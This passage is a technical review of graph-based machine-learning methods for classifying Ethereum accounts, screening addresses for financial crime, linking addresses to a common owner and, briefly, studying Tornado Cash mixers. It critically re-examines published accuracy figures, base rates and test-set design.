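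Ethereum has also had no active mining pools since it replaced mining with staking in 2022, so a model that recognises them is of little use except for studying past activity.

### The transaction patterns behind the types

Zhou and colleagues published the averages of their hand-crafted features for each account type, which give a rough picture of how the types differ. Each average covers few accounts, and a handful of very large accounts probably dominate the figures for exchanges and mining pools. The last row is a group that the paper calls "Common" but does not define.

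| Account type | Days active | Payments received | Senders | Payments sent | Recipients | Contract calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 703 | 88,490 | 29,985 | 88,285 | 46,693 | 66,682 |
| Mining pool | 596 | 69 | 14 | 818,878 | 16,826 | 61,002 |
| Token-sale wallet | 548 | 280 | 219 | 63 | 38 | 691 |
| Phishing or hacking | 77 | 27 | 23 | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| "Common" | 14 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

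Customers deposit to and withdraw from an exchange all the time, so it transacts in both directions with tens of thousands of accounts and stays active for years.

A mining pool mostly pays out ether, because it passes the rewards for new blocks on to its miners. The average pool spent about 367,000 ether but received 5,500 in payments. The payments received don't include the mining rewards, presumably because the network created those directly.

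A token-sale wallet belongs to a project that raises money through an initial coin offering, the advance sale of a new token. In Zhou and colleagues' data, these wallets average 219 senders and only 38 recipients, which makes sense for a wallet that mainly collects money. This seems to contradict their description of the typical pattern as many outgoing payments to supporters.

Phishing accounts receive payments from many victims and pass the money on to a few other accounts, often part of the same scheme. They are also short-lived compared with the businesses in the table.

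It's less clear that Ethident relies on this imbalance between incoming and outgoing payments. Zhou and colleagues trained it to tell 193 exchanges from 193 phishing accounts, then deleted every outgoing payment of the exchanges in the test set. This should make an exchange look much more like a phishing account, but the scores changed by less than 1%. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, and it may be, but the small change also suggests that the model was probably using something other than the payment imbalance. Contract calls are an obvious candidate, since the average exchange made 67,000 of them and the average phishing account 12.

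The same experiment shows that this pair of account types is harder to separate than the 98% score in the main phishing test suggests. Before any deletions, the scores were between 87% and 92%. Part of the difference may be due to the smaller training set, which had about 130 accounts instead of 1,700.

Miao and colleagues added bridges, which move assets from one blockchain to another, and accounts that work with decentralised finance, such as lending and trading programs. They don't describe a typical pattern for either. Both seem easy to recognise, because even a plain graph convolution scored 93% and I²BGNN 97%.

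The invented fundraising account 0x71c4…09be has about 300 senders and one recipient and was active for three weeks. Of the four labelled types, it is closest to a token-sale wallet in its number of senders and to a phishing account in how briefly it was active. It is neither, but a model can only compare it with the examples it was given.

### Who has a label and who doesn't

Zhou and colleagues had labels for about one in 31,000 of the user accounts in their data. Labels are scarce because people have to produce them. Miao and colleagues point out that this work is laborious and that public platforms assign labels by their own internal procedures, with no common standard.

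Newer studies cover a somewhat wider range of account types. Besides the Synthetix accounts, Jia and colleagues used 178 token-sale wallets, 331 MEV bots and 972 airdrop hunters. MEV bots are programs that profit from the order of transactions in a block. Airdrop hunters collect the free tokens that new projects hand out, often using many accounts at once.

None of these data sets has a class for ordinary people; the classes cover businesses, programs and offenders. Airdrop hunters come closest, since many of them are private individuals, but the label describes a specialised activity. Valadares, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping User Behaviors to Identify Professional Accounts in Ethereum Using Semi-Supervised Learning*, published a labelled file of about 17,000 lines for recognising professional accounts. The remaining accounts in it are presumably ordinary users. Someone who receives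 a salary, saves and occasionally buys a token can appear in such data only as a negative example.

An account usually gets a phishing label because a victim or an investigator reported it, so labelled offenders are not a random sample of all offenders. Recall therefore measures how well a model finds accounts that resemble the reported ones. How well it detects schemes that have escaped notice is unknown.

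Korolev found that doubling the number of labelled addresses in an earlier version of the screening system raised recall on Ethereum by only 1.8 percentage points. *R-NTN*, a paper on phishing detection, reports that known phishing accounts are so few and scattered that it is hard to build one connected graph that contains them all and still has a reasonable ratio of normal to phishing accounts. The paper concludes that GNN detectors can score highly and still lack robustness.

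### Where the non-phishing accounts came from

A balanced test uses equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Zhou and colleagues write that they drew the negative examples at random from accounts "with other labels". This works for exchanges, token-sale wallets and mining pools, because each of those tests needs fewer than 200 negatives and there are thousands of phishing accounts to choose from. But the phishing test needs 2,535 negatives, and the other three types have too few accounts to supply them, only 331 in total.

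The papers don't resolve this. *BlockGC* also has 5,070 phishing subgraphs and describes the negatives as "other types of accounts". *Ethident Data*, the team's download page for its data sets, describes the data sets as sampled subgraphs around target accounts and doesn't mention the origin of the negatives.

The team may have used the 331 accounts repeatedly, nearly eight times each on average. Copies of the same account could then have ended up in both the training set and the test set, and the model could have scored well by memorising them. The team may also have used labelled accounts from categories that the paper doesn't list.

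It seems more likely that most of the negatives were unlabelled, everyday accounts, though the evidence is only circumstantial. This would fit the undefined "Common" group in the table of averages. It would also fit the team's earlier work on I²BGNN, for which Shen and colleagues took their negatives from a ready-made list of non-phishing accounts on XBlock, an academic collection of blockchain data.

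The answer affects what the 98% means. If the negatives were everyday accounts, the test is at least relevant to screening the public, but it is also fairly easy. The "Common" accounts received 4 payments on average, while the phishing accounts received 27. Tran and colleagues found a similar gap in HEIG-Phish, the public data set they used, where the median phishing account has 11 incoming edge records and the median normal account has 2. A model could classify many accounts correctly based only on how busy they are, but it would then do worst on busy, innocent accounts such as the fundraiser's.

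### DBG4ETH's near-perfect results

Miao and colleagues used newer data, up to February 2024, and report scores between 97% and 99.5% for all six account types. They also ran Ethident on their data, where it did much worse than in its original publication. It scored 87% on exchanges (originally 94%), 71% on token-sale wallets (originally 94%), 67% on mining pools (originally 87%) and 89% on phishing (originally 98%).

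Ethident may cope poorly with changes in how people use Ethereum, but the results could also differ because the labelled accounts, the size of the subgraphs and possibly the account features were different. Researchers who rerun a rival model also have less reason to tune it carefully than its inventors had. The rerun also seems to have used very small test sets. The four scores exactly match 41 correct answers out of 47, 22 out of 31, 8 out of 12 and 217 out of 244, and each of these totals is about a tenth of the respective data set. If this reconstruction is right, the mining score is based on 12 accounts.

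The DBG4ETH paper's figures for its own model can't all be correct. For exchanges, it reports a precision of 99.46%, a recall of 99.03% and an F1 of 99.51%. F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall, and the reported precision and recall give an F1 of 99.24%.

The likely cause is a copying error. In the rows for exchanges, mining pools and phishing, the precision figure is the same as the accuracy figure, or within 0.01 of it for mining. The other figures are consistent with each other. The exchange row corresponds to a test with 184 accounts in which the model missed one of 103 exchanges and wrongly flagged no other accounts. True precision would then be 100%, and F1 would be 99.51%, as reported. The mining row corresponds to one missed pool in a test with 44 accounts. In both cases the test set would be 40% of the data.

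So the error is probably harmless, but the reconstruction shows that the precise figures rest on little evidence. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate extends to about 12% with one mistake in 44, and to about 3% with one in 184. The results for bridges and decentralised finance fit a single mistake each among 147 accounts.

The same method gives a more worrying result for phishing. The published figures are consistent with a test on 972 accounts in which the model correctly flagged 778 of 786 phishing accounts but also flagged 17 of 186 innocent ones, or about 9%. The F1 score is still 98.4% because about four out of five test accounts were phishing accounts, and F1 does not count innocent accounts that are correctly cleared. Labelling every account in this data set as phishing would give an F1 of about 90%.

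Some of the comparisons with other models may also be unreliable. Four of the eight other models, including Ethident, have identical precision, recall, F1 and accuracy for bridges and for decentralised finance. The two tests involve different accounts, so somebody probably entered the same results twice.

Confidence calibration also has a surprisingly large effect. When Miao and colleagues removed it, the score for mining pools fell from 98% to 78%, and the score for token-sale wallets fell from 97% to 83%. A 20-point difference is hard to explain, because calibration adjusts the probabilities but usually leaves the accounts ranked in nearly the same order, and the decision trees in DBG4ETH's last step respond mainly to that order. The difference could be chance, given 44 test accounts, but anyone who reuses the method should check that no labels from the test accounts enter the calibration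 step.

### From a balanced test to 90 million accounts

Even if Ethident's 98% is entirely correct, it doesn't give the chance that a flagged account is a phishing account. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that truly belong to the class. If the base rate is $\pi$, the model flags a share $r$ of the offenders and a share $f$ of everyone else, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

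The data behind Ethident cover 90,193,755 user accounts, of which 2,535 have a phishing or hacking label. Suppose the model misclassifies 2% of each group, so that $r = 0.98$ and $f = 0.02$. It would flag about 2,480 of the labelled accounts and about 1.8 million of the other 90.2 million, so only about one flag in 730 would point to a known offender.

In the balanced test, by contrast, 98% of the same model's flags would be correct. The difference arises only because that test has fewer innocent accounts for each guilty one.

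Some of the assumptions behind this calculation make the model look worse than it is. The calculation treats everyone without a label as innocent, although many scammers have surely gone unreported. If there were a hundred times as many offenders as there are labels, the model would correctly flag about 248,000 accounts and falsely flag 1.8 million. The share of correct flags would rise sharply, to about one in eight, but most of the people flagged would still be innocent.

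The equal split of errors is also a guess. A model with the same 98% accuracy could miss 3.5% of offenders and falsely flag 0.5% of other accounts, which would reduce the false flags to 450,000. The false-flag rate could just as well be the higher of the two. DBG4ETH's phishing results seem to imply a rate of 9%, which would mean about 8 million false flags.

Nobody knows how well the test accounts represent the population, especially since it is unclear where the negatives came from. Millions of accounts have made only a payment or two, and a model may easily classify nearly all of them as negative. The error rate could be far higher than average for small shops, charities and clubs that collect money from many people.

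An operator can also choose a stricter threshold, but the model will then miss more offenders. If the known offenders are the target and recall stays at 98%, at least half the flags will be correct only if the model falsely flags at most one innocent account in 36,000. A test with 2,535 innocent accounts is far too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the model flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.12%, which would mean more than 100,000 false flags.

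The calculation assumes that investigators screen every account, but most start with a much narrower group. If victims' reports have already produced a list on which one account in ten is a phishing account, the same error rates give a precision of 84%. A classifier of this quality can therefore be good for sorting complaints even if it is very poor for monitoring every account.

### Screening a whole population

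Korolev's September 2026 study is the largest attempt to deal with this problem. Its system scores 835 million addresses, of which 323 million are on Ethereum, 332 million on Tron, 131 million on Base, 39 million on Arbitrum and 10 million on Gnosis. Korolev works for AIDECISIONS, a London company that sells address screening based on this system, and so has a commercial interest in the results. The company has released the training and evaluation code but not the trained model or the graph, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

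Korolev computes a financial-crime score for every address on a chain and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, for example 0.1%, lies above it. A compliance department then knows in advance how many alerts it will have to review. In most studies, researchers choose the threshold on a test set and find out later how many alerts it causes.

The evaluation data include 12,656 Ethereum addresses with a financial-crime label. At an alert rate of 0.1%, the system flags 85% of them. The figures below show recall at three alert rates, along with the population counts.

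| Alert rate | Ethereum addresses flagged | Recall | Known financial-crime addresses among them | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,231,393 | 0.94 | about 11,900 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | about 323,000 | 0.85 | about 10,800 | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 32,313 | 0.67 | about 8,500 | 26% |

The status of the other 312,000 addresses flagged at the 0.1% rate is unknown. Some probably belong to unidentified offenders, and some to people who have done nothing wrong. Korolev states explicitly that the alert rate is not a false-positive rate and that the data don't reveal what share of the flags is false. Precision could be anywhere from 3.3% upwards. Investigating a random sample of a few hundred flagged addresses could narrow this range, though the work would be slow.

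The strictest threshold looks most useful for an investigator with limited time. It flags 1% as many addresses as the loosest threshold but still finds about 70% as many known offenders.

The recall of 0.85 may be somewhat too high, because some of the 12,656 known addresses were used to train the model. Korolev also tested the system on labels not used in training and found a recall of 0.93. That test combined several blockchains and set its threshold on known innocent addresses instead of the whole population, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Known addresses are also a limited guide to new kinds of behaviour, and the system failed to distinguish the activity of Korolev's simulated offenders from the background.

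A second score is meant to recognise automated agents, such as trading bots. At the same alert rate, it found 79% of about 10,000 known agents on Ethereum. The separate score is useful because a bot can behave strangely without doing anything illegal.

Results vary widely between blockchains. On Tron, where only 1,482 addresses have labels, recall at the 0.1% rate was 0.59. Korolev trained the scoring step without labels from Base, Arbitrum or Gnosis, but it still found 86%, 82% and nearly 100% of the known addresses set aside for testing on those chains, respectively. The graph network had already processed these chains' transactions without labels. Korolev considers the Gnosis figure the least informative because nearly all scores there are close to zero and the threshold is unusually low.

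At a nominal alert rate of 0.01%, the system should flag about 13,000 addresses on Base, but it flags only 281 because thousands of addresses have the same score at the threshold. Recall at a given nominal rate is therefore comparable between chains only if one also knows how many addresses the system flagged on each.

#### How much the graph adds

Korolev tested whether the graph network was necessary by training simpler models on the same 25 features and labels. The best was gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees and classifies each address separately. The features already include some information about an address's surroundings, such as how many different partners it has.

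| Recall at a 0.1% alert rate | Ethereum | Tron | Base | Arbitrum | Gnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, features only | 0.831 | 0.594 | 0.544 | 0.657 | 0.947 |
| Graph network | 0.854 | 0.593 | 0.849 | 0.872 | 0.998 |

The graph network gained 2.3 percentage points on Ethereum, or about 290 of the 12,656 known addresses, and nothing on Tron. Its advantage was large on Base and Arbitrum, where the scoring step had no labels from those chains to learn from. The Ethereum and Tron results resemble Ethident's results for exchanges, where 16 totals and averages did almost as well as the network. On a chain with plenty of labels, good summary statistics seem to contain most of the information current models use.

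The choice of simple model matters a lot, though. Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted features, found just 7% of the known addresses on Ethereum. A paper that compares its graph network only with a weak baseline can therefore greatly overstate how much the graph helps.

#### Whether the system could have warned in advance

Korolev also compared the scores with 68 public events, such as hacks and sanctions announcements, whose addresses were on Ethereum or Tron. An event counted as detected if the system flagged at least one of its addresses at the 0.1% alert rate. The system detected 40 of the 68 events, including 23 of the 42 on Ethereum. Random flagging at the same rate would be expected to detect 0.26 events.

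In the detected Ethereum cases, the earliest flagged address had first appeared on the ledger a median of 529 days before the public announcement. This figure measures how old the addresses were, and doesn't mean that the system could have raised the alarm that early. Korolev calls the test a static replay because the scores use each address's complete history, including activity after the announcement.

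The individual cases show that flagging an address is very different from warning of a theft. One flagged address connected with the 2023 theft from the exchange Poloniex was 1,801 days old when the theft became public. Its transactions are unlikely to have revealed the crime five years earlier. In three other cases, the flagged address first appeared after the announcement.

The median also depends on how one counts events. Six of the 23 detected Ethereum events share a publication date and a lead of 1,380.7 days, so they probably involve the same flagged address. If these six count as one, the system detected 18 of 37 events, and the median age falls from 529 days to about 51. The detection rate falls only from 55% to 49%.

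A real test of early warning would recompute the features and the graph network's output using only transactions up to a certain date, then check which addresses the system flags. Korolev describes this test but has not run it.

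## Linking several addresses to one owner

Address linking starts from one address and looks for others with the same owner. Fixed rules rely on a telltale event, such as two accounts paying into the same customer address at an exchange. Learned methods rank all candidates by how closely they resemble the starting address. These methods cover more people, but they list candidates even for someone who owns only one address. In a 2023 test with 595,373 candidates, the best model ranked the right address first for one pair of addresses in five. Three GNNs did so for 2% to 6% of pairs.

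### Rules that need no learning

In 2020, Friedhelm Victor proposed three kinds of rules for linking Ethereum addresses. The most effective one uses deposits at exchanges. An exchange typically creates a separate deposit address for each customer and soon forwards whatever arrives there to one of its main addresses. If two user accounts send funds to the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer.

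Exchanges don't publish these deposit addresses, so a program has to recognise them by their behaviour. Wu, McTighe and colleagues (2022), in *Tutela*, describe a web tool that looks for an address that receives ether from a user account and passes it on to a known exchange within 3,200 blocks, or roughly half a day. The two amounts may differ by at most 0.01 ether, which leaves room for the fee. The tool then rates its confidence that the address in the middle is a deposit address:

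$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{|a_f - a_r|}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{t_f - t_r}{\tau}.$$

Here $a_r$ and $a_f$ are the amounts received and forwarded, $t_r$ and $t_f$ are the block numbers of the two transactions, and the limits are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\tau = 3{,}200$.

Suppose the invented fundraising account 0x71c4…09be sends 2 ether to an address that forwards 1.998 ether to an exchange 320 blocks later. The confidence is $1 - 0.10 - 0.05 = 0.85$. If 0xd2f0…77a5 has also paid into that address, the tool puts both accounts in one cluster. If 0xd2f0…77a5 shares a deposit address at another exchange with a third account, that account joins the cluster too.

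Wu and colleagues assume that any doubt about a cluster comes from doubt about its deposit addresses. But someone who repays a friend by paying into the friend's deposit address would end up in the friend's cluster, possibly with a confidence close to 1. The method also finds no clusters if its limits are too strict and groups strangers together if they are too loose, and Wu and colleagues know of no better way to set them than by hand.

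Another rule uses airdrops, in which a project gives away free tokens. Someone who claims an airdrop with several addresses often sends the tokens to a single address afterwards, so the rule links addresses that sent their airdropped tokens to the same place. Béres and colleagues object that such rules don't generalise well, because they only work for people who took part in particular events.

The last rule uses token approvals, through which a token holder authorises another address to spend their tokens. The authorised address is usually a contract, such as a trading program. When it is a user account, the rule assumes that one person owns both accounts. The rule could therefore put a phishing victim who was tricked into authorising a thief's account in the same cluster as the thief.

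Together, the rules linked 17.9% of the user accounts active in Ethereum's first four years and pointed to more than 340,000 owners with several addresses. Wu and colleagues applied the deposit rule alone to data up to October 2021 and obtained 2.5 million clusters. These average 4.3 user accounts each, which makes about 11 million accounts in total. The paper gives a total of 26 million, which probably includes the deposit addresses. These figures measure the rules' coverage and don't show how many of the links are correct.

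### Three clues and 129 known pairs

To measure correctness, researchers need pairs of addresses already known to share an owner. Béres and colleagues found some by collecting 890 Ethereum Name Service (ENS) names from Twitter. ENS maps readable names such as alice.eth to addresses. Most of the names led to a single address, but 129 led to exactly two, and these became the known pairs. The candidates were 3,321 addresses that had each sent at least five transactions. They belonged to the Twitter users, to members of a public registry of human users, and to users of Tornado Cash, a service that pools deposits to hide where withdrawals come from.

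One of the three clues the team tested was the time of day when an account sends transactions, which may reflect its owner's time zone and routine. They profiled each account by the mean, median and standard deviation of its sending times, and by the share of its transactions in each part of the day. Dividing the day into four to six parts worked best.

The fee profile had the same structure. It used the gas price (the fee per unit of computation) divided by the network's average for that day, because congestion raises everyone's fees. The values peaked around 0.5 and 1, which correspond to the "slow" and "average" settings in wallet software. Users rarely change the setting by hand, so the profile probably reflects the wallet more than the person. It worked less well than the time-of-day profile. Ethereum changed its fee system in 2021, so the fee profile would need a new design. Wu and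 colleagues suggest looking at the formulas wallets now use to set fee limits, which could reveal the software behind a transaction.

The third clue was an account's position in the transaction graph. Béres and colleagues ignored the direction and number of payments and removed addresses with only one connection, which left 16,704 addresses and 132,231 edges. They then tried twelve methods that turn each address into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers.

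Diff2Vec and Role2Vec were the two best methods. In the version of Diff2Vec that Wu and colleagues use, the method starts from one address and keeps adding random neighbours of the addresses collected so far until it has 40. It then walks through this small graph and records which addresses appear within five steps of each other. A small neural network learns vectors that predict which addresses appear close together, so addresses that appear near the same others get similar vectors. Role2Vec instead gives similar vectors to addresses with similar roles. Two accounts that each receive money from many small payers could get similar vectors even if none of those payers are the same and they have no other partners in common.

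To search for an owner's other address, the program ranks all candidates by how close their vectors are to the known address's vector. Béres and colleagues got the best results by combining the rankings of Diff2Vec and Role2Vec with a harmonic average. A candidate in 10th place on one list and 200th on the other gets a combined value of about 19, so a high place on one list outweighs a low place on the other.

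The combination gained 1.6 bits, equivalent to narrowing the 3,321 candidates to about 1,100. An observer would still need about 10 more bits to identify the right one. This average can hide large differences between owners. For example, a method would also gain 1.6 bits if it put the right address among the first 100 for half of the owners, who would lose much of their privacy, and did no better than chance for the rest.

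Diff2Vec and Role2Vec learn vectors from walks through the graph. They are not GNNs, because they don't pass features between neighbouring accounts. Diff2Vec learns a separate vector for each address it trains on, so it needs retraining when new addresses appear, whereas a GNN learns a function that can compute a vector for a new address from its features and neighbours.

### How a GNN scores a pair

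A linking program uses the same GNN $g$ to turn addresses $u$ and $v$ into vectors $g(u)$ and $g(v)$. The pair's score can be the cosine similarity of these vectors or a probability of common ownership that a small second network computes from them. The program then sorts the candidates by score.

During training, the network sees pairs with the same owner and pairs with different owners. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, use the loss

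$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{g(X)\cdot g(X^+)/\tau}}{e^{g(X)\cdot g(X^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} e^{g(X)\cdot g(X_i^-)/\tau}},$$

where $X$ is an address, $X^+$ is another address of the same owner, and $X_1^-, \dots, X_p^-$ belong to other owners. The vectors all have length 1, so the products are cosine similarities. The temperature $\tau$ works as in the similar loss that Ethident uses, but Ethident compares two altered copies of one account's subgraph, whereas here the matching items are two different addresses.

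If the temperature is 0.5, the right pair has a similarity of 0.8, and two wrong pairs have similarities of 0.2 and 0, the loss is 0.41. If the right pair had a similarity of only 0.2, the loss would be 0.98, and training would move that pair's two vectors closer together.

A GNN may also give similar vectors to addresses whose owners are strangers but behave alike. If two people run the same trading bot, their addresses have similar neighbourhoods, even if they are far apart in the graph. Schnoering and colleagues therefore tried adding each address's distance to the busiest addresses in the graph, which records its position as well as its surroundings. With 64 of these busy addresses, a measure of how well the results matched the training clusters rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79.

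Linking also has a lower base rate than most account-type classification, because nearly every candidate address belongs to someone else. If a model wrongly matches only one in a million of these addresses, a search through the 323 million Ethereum addresses in Korolev's screening study would return about 323 false matches, and perhaps the owner's other address if there is one.

### A search among 595,373 accounts

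Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BERT4ETH*, repeated the ENS test with 288 known pairs and a much larger pool of 595,373 candidates, using transactions from 2017 to May 2022. BERT4ETH processes an account's transactions as a sequence of up to 100 items. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the 80% of trading partners that are hidden in the sequence from the rest. The team had too few known pairs to train the model directly on linking addresses, so they ranked candidates by the distance between vectors, as Béres and colleagues had done.

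The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right address appeared among the first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates. The last row, calculated for comparison, assumes a method that recognises the 1,335 ENS accounts in the pool, ranks them first and otherwise guesses.

| Method | First | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution (GNN) | 1.7 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 31.9 |
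| Graph attention (GNN) | 3.1 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 47.6 |
| GraphSAGE (GNN) | 5.9 | 12.9 | 26.4 | 55.9 |
| Diff2Vec | 3.8 | 9.0 | 22.2 | 43.8 |
| Trans2Vec | 6.6 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
| BERT4ETH, basic version | 16.3 | 32.6 | 47.9 | 65.3 |
| BERT4ETH, payments in and out also modelled separately | 20.1 | 36.1 | 51.4 | 68.8 |
| ENS accounts first, in random order | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 75 |

The better version of BERT4ETH ranked 58 of the 288 correct addresses first, compared with 19 for Trans2Vec, a random-walk method, and 17 for GraphSAGE, the best of the GNNs. Hu and colleagues attribute the weak GNN results to popular accounts that almost everyone trades with. Each GNN layer mixes in information from these accounts and their other trading partners, and this information has little to do with the owner.

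But the training procedure may matter more than the type of network. BERT4ETH's training used 5,000 wrong answers for each right one and drew them mostly from popular addresses, so the model learned to give more weight to rare partners. The graph methods used only 20. When Hu and colleagues removed the technique that supplied the additional wrong answers, BERT4ETH put only 2 of the 288 addresses in first place, fewer than any of the GNNs. The test doesn't show how well a GNN would do with the same training.

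The last row of the table casts doubt on the results for the top 1,000. The ENS accounts averaged 615 transactions and the other candidates 19, so a model could probably recognise many ENS accounts by their activity. If it recognised all of them, guessing among them would put the right address in the top 1,000 three times out of four, which is better than any method in the test. The results for first place and the top 10 are much stronger evidence, because this shortcut would hardly help there. Béres and colleagues used a pool of mostly ENS users and similar enthusiasts, so the shortcut would have helped less, which may be one reason their gain looks so modest.

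Success can also depend on which address an investigator starts from. In one pair, one account had 7 transactions and the other 922. When the search started from the quiet account, Diff2Vec and BERT4ETH both ranked the busy one 8th. When it started from the busy account, BERT4ETH ranked the quiet one 20th, but Diff2Vec ranked it 47,641st. The distance between the two accounts' vectors is the same in both directions, so tens of thousands of other accounts must have been closer to the busy one in Diff2Vec. Hu and colleagues give only two such examples, and the other shows the same pattern.

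Jia and colleagues report a score of 90.5% for "de-anonymization" with KGBERT4Eth, but they tested how well the model sorts accounts into four types, so their result isn't comparable with the 20% score for finding an owner's second address.

### What GNNs add to Bitcoin's rules

Bitcoin researchers have many more training pairs, because addresses that pay together in one transaction usually share an owner. This rule is sometimes wrong, and its errors have consequences outside research. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) examines the rule because police forces widely use address clustering to trace illicit funds.

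Schnoering and colleagues used a GNN to look for addresses wrongly grouped under one owner. They trained it on clusters produced by this and similar rules, then arranged the addresses within each cluster in a tree, joining the most similar addresses first. If two branches join only at a large distance, the method splits the cluster because the branches may belong to different owners. They ran the experiments on an ordinary Mac without using its graphics processor.

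For an independent test, the team took 500 transactions involving addresses already labelled with the names of businesses or other organisations, and left out private individuals. The table shows the results for pairs of these addresses, as percentages of all pairs.

| Method | Same owner, linked | Same owner, missed | Different owners, linked | Different owners, kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
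| Rules | 42.6 | 15.8 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| GNN without the rules' clusters | 38.0 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| Rules, then split by the GNN | 32.9 | 25.5 | 8.8 | 32.8 |

The rules had wrongly linked 55% of the pairs with different owners, and splitting reduced this to 21%. But the share of same-owner pairs left unlinked rose from 27% to 44%. Balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of pair equal weight, improved from 59.2% to 67.6%. The method can only divide clusters, so it can't recover links that the rules missed. It is more useful for avoiding false accusations than for finding all of a suspect's money. The error rates apply to this selection of transactions and may differ elsewhere on Bitcoin.

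A second test used pairs of addresses from CoinJoins, transactions in which unrelated people combine their payments to defeat the rule. Without special safeguards, the rules linked every pair. The GNN without the rules' clusters kept between 25% and 46% of the pairs apart, depending on how it built the tree. It had learned that addresses close together in the graph usually share an owner, but a CoinJoin puts strangers' addresses close together. After the team added other CoinJoins to the training data as examples of different owners, the GNN kept between 58% and 63% apart. A linking model for Ethereum could make the same mistake with strangers who use the same small service, unless its training data include such cases.

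### Known pairs and leaked edges

The ENS pairs come from people who connected two addresses to one public name. Someone who wants to keep a salary account separate from one used for a political donation is unlikely to do that, and would probably also avoid sending money between the two or using the same services with both. Success rates for ENS users are therefore likely to be higher than they would be for careful people. There is no obvious way to correct for this, because well-hidden links don't appear in the data as known pairs.

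Researchers could instead train on clusters from the deposit rule, which would give them millions of pairs, but the model would also learn the rule's mistakes. They would first have to remove the shared deposit addresses from the graph. Otherwise, the model could score highly by detecting that two accounts share a deposit address, which is how the rule paired them. Béres and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test on mixer users. They had identified some pairs by a direct payment between the two addresses, so they deleted those payments before testing the graph methods.

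In *Tutela*, Wu and colleagues tested the deposit rule and the Diff2Vec embedding on 1,028 groups of addresses derived from ENS names. The rule recovered 39.4% of the links, Diff2Vec 37.8%, and the two together 44.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the methods find different types of cluster, but by these figures about 32 of Diff2Vec's 38 percentage points were links that the rule also found. This overlap is unsurprising, because Diff2Vec's graph included the deposit addresses, and accounts that share one are already close together in it.

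Recall also doesn't measure how many suggestions are wrong. Diff2Vec proposed nine partners for each of 131 million addresses. The ENS groups had four addresses on average, so at most a third of the suggestions for their members could have been right, and all nine are wrong for someone with only one address.

### Owners with few connections

Some links can't be recovered from a graph with any model. *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (Bingham, 2027) demonstrates this with leaked records of offshore companies, such as the Panama Papers. Bingham removed 84,172 known ownership links from a graph of 814,344 companies and other entities, then tested whether the owners could be identified from the remaining connections. For each company, a method had to choose between the true owner and a decoy, another owner with a similar number of connections, so guessing would be right half the time.

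| Owner's remaining connections | Ownership links | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,303 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 32,614 | 55.9% |
| 2–3 | 29,542 | 66.5% |
| 4–7 | 3,417 | 74.8% |
| 8–15 | 881 | 78.1% |
| 16–40 | 239 | 76.4% |
| 41 or more | 176 | 95.5% |

These results come from a simple score based on shared neighbours, with ties counted as half a success. A trained GNN did somewhat better for owners with connections, but it also scored exactly 50% for those without any. Bingham proves that this must happen, because a method that uses only the graph's structure has to give the same score to nodes in identical positions. If 1,000 owners have no connections, they all get the same score, and the chance of ranking the true one first is at most 1 in 1,000. Isolated owners account for about a fifth of the links, and 94% of the links belong to owners with three connections or fewer.

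Having many connections makes an owner easier to find only if those connections lead to the owner's holdings. In the Pandora Papers, even owners with 16 to 40 connections were no easier to find than isolated owners, because their connections almost never led to the companies they owned.

Bingham also found that badly chosen decoys can make a useless method look excellent. In one test, the success rate rose from 58% with fair decoys to 99% when all the decoys were connected to the company, because the model only had to pick the candidate without a visible connection. In another, a GNN's rate rose from 67% to 88% when the decoys came from all company officers instead of only from owners, because the model could then succeed by recognising what owners generally look like. The ENS test by Hu and colleagues has a similar weakness, since most of its candidates were ordinary accounts and the right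 answers were always ENS accounts. Bingham recommends drawing decoys from the same population as the true answer, with a similar number of connections or, better, an equivalent position in the graph. Results should also be reported by how many other nodes are structurally indistinguishable from the true answer, because the number of connections is only a rough guide to this.

The proof applies only partly to Ethereum. Every account that has sent a transaction has at least one connection, and the times, amounts and fees of its transactions can distinguish it from accounts in the same position. But Béres and colleagues removed addresses with a single connection from their graph and gave them all the same average vector, so these addresses had identical embeddings. The published tests also leave out many of the hardest cases, because Béres and colleagues required at least five sent transactions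 and Hu and colleagues required at least three transactions in total.

When the ledger has too little information to link addresses, outside information can help. *Pseudonymity at Risk* (Smirnov, Schmid and Victor, 2026) studies how clues from social media and data leaks can be matched to activity on Ethereum. Such clues can link an address to a person as well as to another address.

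## Matching deposits and withdrawals in mixers

A mixer pools many people's deposits so that an observer can't tell which deposit paid for which withdrawal. The methods in this section study how people behave before, during and after using Tornado Cash, the main mixer on Ethereum, rather than attacking its cryptography. Matching a deposit to a withdrawal is a form of address linking, so it doesn't reveal the owner's name.

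Two simple rules match about one in eight Tornado Cash withdrawals on Ethereum to a deposit, mostly because users made avoidable mistakes. Graph neural networks have much better reported results, but developers tested them largely on pairs that such rules had already found. In a study of 27 thefts, the same rules identified less than 2% of the thieves' addresses.

### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash has separate pools for deposits of exactly 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether, and others for tokens. Everyone in a pool pays in and takes out the same sum, so the amount of a single payment can't be used to match a deposit to a withdrawal. Suppose the owner of the invented fundraising account 0x71c4…09be wants to move 1 ether to a new address, 0x3b8e…c41d, without visibly linking the two.

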